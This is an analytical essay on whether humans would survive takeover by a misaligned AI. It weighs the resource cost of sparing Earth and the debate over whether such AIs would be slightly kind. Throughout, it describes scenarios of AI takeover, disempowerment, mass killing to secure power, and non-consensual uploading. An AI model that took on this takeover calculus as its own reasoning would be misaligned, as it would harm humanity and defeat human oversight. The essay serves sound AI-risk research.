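# Would likely human survival under a misaligned AI lower the priority of AI risk?

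## What is being claimed, and what counts as survival?

Research on AI risk deals with the harm AI could do as it comes to outperform the people who build it. Much of this research is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train today's systems on examples and rewards, but they can't reliably tell what goals a system has ended up with. Many researchers worry most about takeover, in which misaligned AIs take effectively all power from humanity without its consent.

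Writers have often treated AI takeover and human extinction as a single event. They reason that an AI with no interest in people would still use the land, energy and matter people depend on, so people would die as its industry spread, much as animals die when engineers flood a valley for a reservoir. Other writers, including some who are deeply worried about takeover, doubt this. They point out that the universe is very large and people need very little of it. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) could let humanity live by giving up a tiny share of its resources. Even slight kindness might therefore save people, where slight kindness means a preference for helping existing weaker beings that is just strong enough for an agent to devote that tiny share to them. If these writers are right, a takeover need not end in extinction, and it is fair to ask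 whether AI risk still deserves the priority that researchers and funders have given it.

### The argument in steps

The case for lowering that priority goes like this:

1. Sparing Earth, or at least the people on it, would cost a superintelligence a negligible share of its resources.
2. A misaligned AI would probably care about people enough to bear that cost, or some other party would pay it to do so.
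3. So people would probably survive a takeover.
4. AI risk has its high priority because a takeover would mean human extinction.
5. So the priority of AI risk should fall.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Step 1 depends on physics and engineering, mainly on how long an AI would have to delay its expansion to keep people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Step 2 depends on the motives of systems that nobody has built yet, and on whether anyone else in the universe would be willing and able to compensate an AI for sparing humans. There is much less evidence on step 2.

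Step 3 does not follow from the first two steps alone. The fact that keeping people alive would take few resources protects them only from dying as a by-product of the AI's industry. Redwood Research lists two other ways a takeover could kill. The AIs might kill large numbers of people because doing so would make the takeover easier or their hold on power more secure, or they might have preferences about humans that they can satisfy only by killing people or altering them beyond recognition. A very small motive to keep humans alive would do little to prevent either.

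Step 4 is the first to involve a moral judgement. Part of it is factual, since one can look up the reasons that people who work on AI risk give for their work. The rest is the judgement that a takeover is so terrible because everyone dies, and that a takeover people survived would be a far smaller evil. No estimate of an AI's energy budget could settle that. One can accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 5, as Redwood Research does. Its notes treat extinction as the less likely result of a takeover, but advise that lowering one's estimate of it from 90% to 10% should probably change little about what one does, because humanity would still have lost its power and the future would probably be much worse.

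### Who survives, and as what

Extinction means that every human is dead, so a takeover that killed seven billion people and left one billion alive would not count. Anyone who gives a probability of "survival given takeover", meaning that people live on if a takeover happens, therefore needs to specify how many people they mean.

Survival in the sense of step 3 could mean an untouched Earth with eight billion people on it. It could also mean people living in a shelter on an Earth whose oceans have boiled away, since keeping human bodies alive takes fewer resources than keeping the planet habitable. Redwood Research also counts people as alive if they agree to be uploaded, which means that an AI scans their brain and runs it as a computer program. It counts people as dead if they are uploaded and would object on reflection, or if an AI rewires them, without informed consent, into people with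 wildly different preferences.

"Survival" can also refer to civilisation rather than people. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on what those who care about the long-term future should aim for, considers the rule that one should maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. Under that rule, work on AI alignment, the effort to give AIs the goals their developers intend, would no longer be a priority, because AIs that had killed every human would themselves be a civilisation of human origin. Hardly anyone who hopes a misaligned AI would be merciful means survival in this sense.

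If humans do survive, the usual picture is disempowerment, in which they permanently have little say over the future and hold a tiny share of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts this endowment at roughly 10²² star systems, of which a humanity confined to the Solar System would have one.

### Existential catastrophe without extinction

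The term "existential risk" has covered more than extinction since the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome, if it happens, is an existential catastrophe.

Under this definition, a catastrophe can be existential even if humans survive it. Bostrom based the category on what he called terminal risks, which would either annihilate their victims or permanently prevent them from living anything close to the life they had hoped for. Death and life imprisonment are both terminal for a person, as genocide and permanent enslavement are for a people. Of his four classes of existential catastrophe, only "bangs" consist of sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop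 into anything greater. In a "shriek", a more advanced form of life arises, but only within an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value. Bostrom classed badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, giving the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the Solar System into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. But a takeover that left survivors would belong in one of the other classes, depending on what the AIs did afterwards.

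An existential catastrophe does not require human extinction. The standard illustration compares humans to giant pandas, which people have decided to conserve while holding all the power over them. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* in the same way.

Human extinction is not sufficient for existential catastrophe either. Our descendants might evolve so far that biologists would class them as a new species, or some other kind of being might replace humans altogether. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that neither event need be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient. She adds in a footnote that even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without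 existential catastrophe, provided that it went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, took the same view. Its FAQ, quoted in the reference entry *Existential risk*, explains that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species.

For most purposes, it is enough to define an existential catastrophe as extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The exception for worthy successors matters only when someone argues that misaligned AIs would qualify.

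In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately left vague how drastic a loss of humanity's potential must be to count as an existential catastrophe. But he did say, in a passage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, that the greater part of that potential must be gone and "very little remains". Keeping only one star system out of 10²² would seem to qualify if potential is measured by resources. Someone who thinks that a few billion long and happy lives around one star are already most of what is worth having would disagree, and the definition doesn't settle which view is right.

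### What people mean by "doom"

Outside academic papers, people rarely use Bostrom's term this carefully. They talk instead about "p(doom)", the probability a person assigns to a disastrous outcome from AI, and "doom" has no settled meaning. Suppose Alice's figure is 90%. She thinks AIs will very probably end up with the power and the resources, but she is not especially concerned that they will kill everyone. Bob, who uses "doom" only for AIs killing everyone, is puzzled and asks why they would do that. He gives a figure of 5% and says building AI is worth the risk. He also thinks humanity is 95% likely to be powerless afterwards, which he accepts in exchange for the technology. Alice wrongly concludes that he puts the chance of disempowerment at 5%.

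Alice and Bob expect nearly the same future. They disagree about whether a future in which people survive without power is acceptable, which is the question in step 4. They never discuss that question because they only exchange percentages.

A single forecaster's estimates can cause the same confusion. In 2023, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a set of guesses that *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into diagrams. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%. He gave a further 9% to most humans dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15% to humanity wrecking its prospects in some other way, such as creating a permanent dystopia. The takeover figure and these last two add up to a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes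 up its future. He could truthfully give his p(doom) as 11%, 22%, 46%, or 20%, which is the total probability that most humans die.

Bob's usage has some merit, because most people judge a possible future by comparing it with the present. Humanity owns no other galaxies today, so many people find it absurd to group losing them with the violent death of everyone alive. But the meaning of a word used this way depends on the speaker's forecast. Someone who thinks any AI able to take over would also kill everyone has no reason to distinguish death from disempowerment, while someone who expects the AI to show a little mercy thinks a takeover would more likely lead to disempowerment without death. Stating the two figures separately avoids this problem.

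"Existential" causes similar confusion. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, gives Bostrom's wide definition but then treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable, because it considers only the scenarios where they overlap. Ord's best-known estimate is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. The media have repeatedly reported this as a chance of extinction, as Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk*.

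Some critics think that the journalists use "existential" more accurately. When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that the country might cease to exist, and they would feel misled if only its prospects of growth were in danger. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint, but replies that it is a reason to rename the wider category, which analysts would still need. One could also say that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. That seems right as a point about terminology.

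Cremer and Kemp raise a more serious objection, which a change of name would not answer. They argue that a definition in terms of lost potential builds in one group's view of what the future is for. On Bostrom's account, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would consider this as bad as nuclear extinction. They recommend studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. That separation is useful here because anyone who starts from "AI is an existential risk" in Bostrom's sense has already assumed that survival under a misaligned AI might be worth very little, which a defender of step 4 denies.

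### Chances and stakes

The rest of the dispute needs two pieces of arithmetic. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. To find the chance that a takeover occurs and kills most people, one multiplies the probability of takeover by the probability of mass death given takeover. Christiano's figures imply 50% for the second factor:

22% × 50% = 11%

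Steps 1 to 3 of the argument concern only the second factor. Even if a misaligned AI would spare humans, a takeover is just as likely.

An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a takeover that kills most people counts as a loss of 100, and one that most people survive counts as a loss of *d*. On the same figures, each has a probability of 11%, so the expected loss from takeover is 0.11 × 100 + 0.11 × *d*, or 11 + 0.11*d*. If every takeover killed most people, the expected loss would be 22. If losing control of the future is no loss so long as people live, *d* is 0 and the expected loss halves to 11. If losing control is as bad as mass death, *d* is 100, the expected loss stays at 22, and the odds of survival make no difference. If *d* is 50, the expected loss is 16.5. Defending step 4 means arguing that *d* is close to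 0.

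## How much would it cost a superintelligence to spare Earth?

An AI that spared Earth would give up some sunlight, some energy to keep people alive and, most importantly, some time. These losses differ by many orders of magnitude. Their relative size also depends on the baseline, such as the Sun's output or the whole cosmic endowment of roughly 10²² stars.

### Sunlight

Writers on this subject usually assume that a superintelligence would get its energy from a Dyson swarm. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes such a swarm as a mass of separate collectors that orbit close to a star and convert its light into useful energy. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave Earth without daylight unless the AI let some of the light through.

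The amount is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with radius *R* and area π*R*². By the time sunlight reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere with radius *d*, Earth's distance from the Sun, and area 4π*d*². Earth's share of the light is the first area divided by the second:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With *R* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the same figure. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence for this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. He thinks a superintelligence that didn't care about people would refuse, but he agrees that the amount is small.

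The calculation leaves out Earth's motion around the Sun. A permanent gap in the swarm would have to be a ring that follows Earth's whole orbit. The ring would be 2π*d* long and 2*R* wide, so it would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. It would let through about 90,000 times as much light as the gap in the original calculation, and the equivalent amount for Arnault would be about $7 million.

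An AI could avoid most of this extra loss. A collector shades Earth only while it is directly between Earth and the Sun, so it could turn edge-on for that moment and work normally the rest of the time. The average loss would then fall back to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The AI would probably have to do something like this anyway, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so no ring in that plane would stay empty. Even losing the full ring would matter little to an AI heading for other stars, since it amounts to one part in 23,000 of a single star's output.

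Heat is a more serious complication. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that a swarm must radiate away all the energy it consumes, except any it beams out of the system in another form. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, its infrared would bring Earth about as much power as sunlight does now, in addition to the sunlight coming through the gap. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the power a planet absorbs, so doubling the power would warm Earth by roughly 50 °C.

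Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concluded that a swarm of silicon solar panels could coexist with life on Earth and stay cool enough to work well only if it were beyond Earth's orbit. But a complete swarm there would trap heat and warm Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

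An AI limited to this design would give up 96% of the Sun's power to keep Earth habitable, far more than one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence could probably do better, for example by pointing its radiators away from Earth or shielding the planet from infrared. But one part in 2.2 billion is a minimum, because it counts only the sunlight and leaves out the engineering needed to keep the rest of the swarm from overheating Earth. Even the larger loss hardly matters on the scale of the cosmic endowment. The remaining 4% of the Sun's power is more than a trillion times what humanity uses today, which should be plenty for sending probes to other stars, and an AI that gave up the Sun entirely would lose one star in 10²².

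### Energy for human bodies

People could also live without natural sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need:

8 × 10⁹ × 100 W = 8 × 10¹¹ W, or 800 gigawatts

That much power is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, which is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and about one part in 250,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

This figure covers only the energy that bodies use. If growing food wasted 99% of the energy put into it, the share would rise a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁻¹³. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that humanity currently controls about 12 trillion watts of power, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. On any of these figures, keeping people fed and warm would take far less energy than lighting the whole planet.

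### Delay

Redwood Research and Paul Christiano both think that sparing people would set an AI back mainly by slowing its industrial growth. An AI that built factories and power plants on Earth as fast as it could would wreck the climate long before it finished a Dyson swarm. Christiano considers this a more plausible way for people to die than the loss of sunlight, and he regards the energy an AI could get by burning the biosphere as negligible. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to limit its industry there and build more elsewhere.

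A rough model shows how long sparing Earth might delay an AI. On Ord's figures, the Sun delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to Earth, so an AI could raise humanity's energy use more than 150-fold before its machines added 1% to that heat. The extra 1% would warm Earth by about 0.7 °C. If energy use then grew another hundredfold, the machines would heat Earth as much as the Sun does, and few people would survive outdoors. Suppose the AI stops at 1% and moves all further growth into space. It starts there with a hundredth of the industry it could have built on Earth, so it is about seven doublings behind (2⁷ is 128). If its industry doubles every month, it loses about seven months, and if it doubles every day, about a week.

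The length of the delay therefore depends on how fast an AI economy would grow, which nobody knows. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would cause a delay of "more like a month than a year". He thought that people who expect a much more sudden takeoff, as MIRI does, should expect a delay of hours or days. Redwood Research similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

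Delay has a price because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Galaxies keep crossing what cosmologists call the event horizon, the distance that light leaving now could ever cover, and once a galaxy has crossed it nothing sent from here can reach it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already done so. Ord calls the region inside this horizon the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year a year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

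3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. A one-month delay loses a twelfth of that, or one part in 60 billion. The last two rows of the table use Ord's percentages, and the others come from dividing his yearly figure.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost, out of 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.5 billion |
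| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 170 billion |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 trillion |
| One million years | 0.02% | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| One billion years | 20% | 2 × 10²¹ |

These shares hardly depend on how fast the AI's spacecraft are. Slower craft reach fewer galaxies in total, but Ord finds that they lose nearly the same proportion of them to a delay at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. The shares do depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, an AI might lose even less by waiting.

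Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. The Sun has roughly five billion years of fuel left, so each year of delay loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining light. Ord thinks starlight may be a minor resource anyway, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and an advanced civilisation might find ways to get energy from much more of that mass, such as dropping matter into black holes.

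By sparing Earth, an AI would give up a tiny share of the resources it could obtain, but an enormous amount in absolute terms. A month's delay would lose it about 20 stars for every person alive. Whether an AI would accept that loss depends on what it wants, but it would be giving up resources it could use.

### From an intact Earth to scanned minds

Christiano guessed, without a calculation, that the extra resources an AI could get by killing humans are between one billionth and one trillionth of the total. We can check this against Ord's figures, by which a billionth of the affectable universe corresponds to five years of delay and a trillionth to a little under two days. Christiano's guess of about a month's delay falls within that range.

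For comparison, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the entire species. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year, a small part of even a small town's budget.

The cost also depends on how much the AI preserves. Redwood Research ranks three options:

- An intact Earth is the most expensive, because the AI has to restrain its industry enough to protect the oceans, the climate and other species. Redwood Research's estimate of less than a billionth covers even this option.
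- Keeping people in shelters is cheaper, because the AI need not protect anything outside them. Energy would hardly be an obstacle, since 800 gigawatts is so little. Most of the cost would be the time spent on construction and on moving eight billion people.
- Keeping people only as scanned minds is cheapest, at perhaps a trillionth or less. A scan needs no air, food or living space, and the AI could store it and run it later, when computers were plentiful.

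Leaving Earth intact would take about a thousand times as many resources as scanning everyone, so an AI could care enough to scan everyone and still take Earth apart. Scanning is the least demanding option, but it is also the most open to dispute, because an upload made without consent may not count as survival.

### When Earth is all the AI has

These shares all compare what the AI would give up by sparing Earth with what it could eventually own. At first, it owns no other stars, and Earth is its only source of material. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay arguing that advanced AI would probably dismantle the Sun within 10,000 years, suggests that consuming Earth would provide more than enough computing power to work out how. An AI at that stage might see Earth as all it has to expand with.

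Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this objection in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). He argued that an AI could lose a substantial fraction of the future if it cannot convert its home planet into the best possible base. He thought it might quickly scan people's brains and revive them a few years later, but he would be surprised if it left the people now alive as they were.

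David Matolcsi replied that he would be surprised if keeping humanity alive delayed the AI by more than a year. He estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one hundred-millionth of the universe. That is a generous upper limit, about 50 times Ord's figure for a year. I see no flaw in his reasoning.

 

Sparing Earth would set the AI's growth back by some number of doublings. Once it caught up, its only permanent loss would be the galaxies that cosmic expansion had carried out of reach during the delay. Earth also has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, and an AI with a foothold in space could mine the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids instead.

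Habryka then conceded that sparing people might not cost much if the AI's victory was already guaranteed, though he still doubted that an AI would find it worthwhile. He said most of the cost comes from the danger of waiting, because in each extra year that Earth is left unconverted, someone could build a hostile AI or something else could go wrong.

This version of the objection is much stronger. Suppose a year's delay gives a rival one chance in a thousand of taking everything. The AI's expected loss is then a thousandth of the endowment, five million times what it loses to cosmic expansion in that year. Ord uses the same comparison to argue that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if it improves the chance of a successful launch by even one part in 5 billion. For an AI whose position is not yet secure, the risk from rivals outweighs everything else in the calculation.

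Christiano argues that the danger shrinks as the AI grows stronger. He accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it well below one in a billion. Keeping every person under close surveillance by ten AI guards, each running on 10 kilowatts, would use 8 × 10¹⁴ watts, or two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. Matolcsi grants that a takeover could be very violent until the AI can stop anyone from building a competitor, but he does not see why it would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina.

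These replies apply to an AI that has already secured its position and can wait. They don't show that sparing Earth would require little sacrifice during the takeover itself, and it would also be a large sacrifice for AIs that are racing one another or that heavily discount the future.

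## Would a misaligned AI care enough to pay that cost?

Sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources, but this protects people only if the AI has some reason to do it. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, all accept that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them as a by-product of its other plans. They disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be wholly indifferent, and about how much a small amount of care would help.

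### An AI that does not care at all

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the energy in Earth's biosphere as well as the Sun's, rather than leave Earth alone because the Sun offers far more, as people often suggest. It would use the biosphere as long as extracting the energy took less than it yielded. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. That gain is trivial, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo it. It would also have a further reason to get rid of people, because they might build a rival superintelligence.

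Soares compares humans to horses. The number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and the remaining ones are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI would need a similar fondness for humans, unless someone else gave it something in exchange for keeping them alive.

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault and the $77 makes the same point. In the essay, which MIRI published, he says he meant it only as an answer to enthusiasts for rapid AI progress who think superintelligences will leave humanity alone simply because the Solar System is large. The comparison works against that argument because being rich is no reason to spend money on something one has no interest in. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he could afford only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things he could spend it on.

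The comparison doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no interest in people. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and treats what AIs will want as a separate, longer argument. Wealth still matters, because the richer an agent is, the less it needs to care about something to give it a particular amount. If Arnault divided his money in proportion to his concerns, a cause that received one part in two billion of his concern would get $77. He also has a reason to turn strangers away that an AI would lack. If he paid one of them, millions more would ask, whereas only one species would be asking the AI to leave it its planet.

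### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano measures kindness by the share of an agent's resources that it would spend on helping existing weaker beings get what they want. He is interested only in tiny shares, and he sets aside AIs with spite or other strong preferences incompatible with human survival.

Christiano's main evidence comes from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He thinks people would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker beings. An AI that did the same would have nearly 60,000 times what it needed to cover a month's delay. He thinks even a billionth would be enough to keep people alive in their own bodies.

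People also slaughter animals in enormous numbers, and spend far more on meat, milk and eggs than on animal welfare. Christiano answers that people kill cows to get something they want, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. That seems right. Giving up animal products would cost most people far more than a millionth of their income, while an AI would gain less than a billionth of its eventual resources by killing humanity. But it also means that an AI as kind as humans are would spare people only while doing so required little sacrifice, which might not be the case during the takeover itself.

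Christiano thinks the messiness of AI preferences makes it more likely that AIs would share the trait. Human motives are a jumble, and training may well give AIs a jumble of their own. The more separate preferences an AI has, the more chances there are that one of them is kind. Suppose it has *n* preferences of equal weight, and each independently has a probability *p* of being kind. The probability that at least one is kind is:

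1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

If an AI has a billion preferences (*n*) and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance (*p*) of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%, and a single kind preference would receive a billionth of the AI's resources. With a hundred preferences and the same *p*, the chance falls to one in ten million. Yudkowsky's essay at one point imagines an AI whose goals have a hundred pieces. The argument therefore works only if the AI has an extremely large number of preferences or kind preferences aren't extremely rare, and nobody knows *n* or *p*.

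Christiano adds that a trait this small would barely hinder an agent, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. By the same reasoning, they would do little to create it. He accepts that the outcome depends mainly on what kinds of mind a process happens to produce.

Training may give even a misaligned AI some concern for people, because developers train AIs to imitate text by humans, who are often kind, and then reward behaviour that seems kind. In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty are more likely to shape the motives of today's AIs because they learn these concepts early in training. Evolution, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of doing so. But Carlsmith notes that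 an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, and he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs are strange and alien.

### How humans became kind

Many of the objections to Christiano's case try to explain human kindness away, or to show that it is a poor guide to AIs. He answered several in his exchange with Soares:

| Objection | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to align AIs, so nobody can make them kind. | Evolution made no effort to make humans kind, and they became kind anyway. |
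| Humans ask about kindness only because they happen to have it, like a marksman who draws the target around his bullet hole. | Any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether it will be kind. Asking whether AIs will like art would be different, because that question comes from a human quirk. |
| Human kindness is a misfire of care for kin or babies. | Training could misfire in similar ways, for example by rewarding AIs for doing what people like. |
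| Kindness is a flaw that comes from compressing the design of a brain into a genome. | Training produces flaws of its own, and nobody has shown that they are less likely to lead to kindness. People can tell kin from strangers, and still care a little about strangers. |
| Kindness should be rare among possible minds, and one example can't change that much. | The claim that it should be rare is a guess about minds nobody has seen, and is weaker evidence than one observed case. |

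Soares restates the reasoning about the single example in numbers. After seeing kindness arise once, we might start with roughly a 50% chance that it will arise again. Peculiarities of human history could lower that to 10%, but they shouldn't lower it to 0.1%, especially when the kindness is so weak. This is a sensible way to treat a single case, but it also limits optimism, since one case can't raise the figure far above 50% either.

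Soares himself thinks the peculiarities matter more than this. In *niceness is unnatural*, he argues that kindness probably helped our ancestors by making them better allies, but that other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could have done the same. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice, and a mind that differed in those details might not be recognisably kind. Soares also finds it plausible that people feel empathy because the brain models others with the same machinery it uses for itself. An AI with a different design could picture someone's pain without reacting as if the pain were its own.

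A comment on *the curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* gives another explanation, based on the work of Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how cooperation evolves. Our ancestors dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly, and those neighbours tended to share their genes and therefore their strategies, so cooperation benefited them. A powerful AI would have no such history with humans, and little reason to treat its choices as correlated with theirs.

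Yudkowsky has a similar list of about ten contingencies behind human kindness, including religion, empathy and the need to trade favours. Christiano replies that such a list supports his side, because if ten unrelated features of human life each made people a little kinder, other minds will probably have some features that do the same. Whether he is right depends on how the features combine. If each adds some kindness, an AI with only a few of them would still be slightly kind, which is all his case requires. If kindness needs all ten, and an AI has an independent 50% chance of having each one, the probability of kindness is 1 in 1,024. Most of the features seem more likely to add up, since religion or empathy can make someone kinder without the other.

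Christiano finds one objection compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were dumb, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept optimising them as they became clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become clever. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage in training. An AI that spent long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eventually stop being kind.

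Competition between AIs could have the same effect after training. The claim that selection ignores small traits fails here, because an AI that held back its industry to spare Earth would fall behind a rival that didn't, and in a close race that could decide who wins. A patient AI could compete as ruthlessly as the others and be kind once its position was secure. But by then Earth might be uninhabitable, in which case people would survive only if the AI had already moved them into shelters or scanned them.

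### Kindness of the wrong sort

Most of Soares's reply to Christiano concerns what an AI's kindness would consist of. He calls it "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many connotations. He grants that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. But he thinks there are many ways to satisfy such preferences, and that an AI is unlikely to end up with the one people would want.

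*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has a list of examples, which they offer as illustrations and not as predictions:

- The AI grants every wish within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
- It separates people so that they can't kill one another, and then all but the most cautious ruin their own minds or lives with their wishes.
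- It builds a small habitable world and satisfies all the desires people seem to have, including desires for revenge that they might have outgrown.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, or lets those values change but steers them towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts all animals as people, more or less equally, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.
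- It scans everyone's brain and leaves the scans alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the system become permanent dictators.

In the exchange with Christiano, Soares asks whether a pseudokind AI that satisfied a baby's present preferences would let the baby grow up. He thinks the right approach is to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. He doesn't doubt that a superintelligence could do this, but he thinks few of the possible kinds of pseudokindness would motivate it to.

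Soares also denies that humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend it helping them develop into beings that understand friendship. He expects humans would treat a young alien species the same way. If he is right, the one observed example is weaker evidence than Christiano thinks, because human care for others comes mixed with a wish to improve them. The book's supplement makes the same point about conservation. People want to preserve nature, but a more capable humanity would probably stop insect larvae from eating other animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them. This also weakens the argument from messy preferences, because the formula above assumes that each preference operates independently.

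Christiano replies that when people see that a creature strongly dislikes the help on offer, they usually try something else. He thinks some utilitarians might help humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but that most people would ask the humans, learn that they don't want to die, and leave them alive. Respecting someone's preferences often means respecting their autonomy, which doesn't require a theory of what they would want if they were wiser. Another participant points out that an agent worried about getting an alien species' preferences wrong could leave that species alone.

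By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive and warp them, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, he and Yudkowsky still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies.

Soares is right that slight kindness wouldn't guarantee anyone a good life, but his reply is weaker as an argument that everyone would die. In most of the examples, people are still alive, at least for a time. Most interpretations of what people want also tend to include staying alive. Most people say they want to live and act accordingly, and they would presumably still want to after long reflection. An AI could therefore misunderstand many human preferences and still recognize this one.

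### Replacing people with something better

Even if an AI slightly liked humans, it might replace them with something it liked more. Habryka expects that an AI with some regard for humanlike beings would care about an idealised version of them. He speculates that for an AI that began as a language model, the ideal might be a mind far better than any human at producing internet text. He also doubts that "caring about the preferences of existing weak agents" would survive as an AI's understanding grew. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that people today spend nothing on the gods in the sky, but this is because people no longer think in terms of gods, not because they have become harsher. A superintelligence might likewise find the concept of a weak agent's preferences confused.

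*niceness is unnatural* describes a similar danger. Suppose an AI notices that it is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. It might resolve the inconsistency by dropping niceness altogether, whereas a person might decide to be nicer to people out of sight.

Whether an agent would replace something it slightly likes can depend on whether its returns to resources diminish. Suppose an AI spends resources *h* on humanlike beings and *m* on its main project. If the total value is *ah* + *bm*, with *a* smaller than *b*, each unit of resources adds more value in the main project, so humanlike beings get nothing. If returns diminish, so that the value is *a* ln *h* + *b* ln *m*, the AI does best by giving humanlike beings a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its resources. When *a* is a billionth of *b*, that share is about a billionth. Christiano's description of kindness as a share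 of resources fits an AI with diminishing returns.

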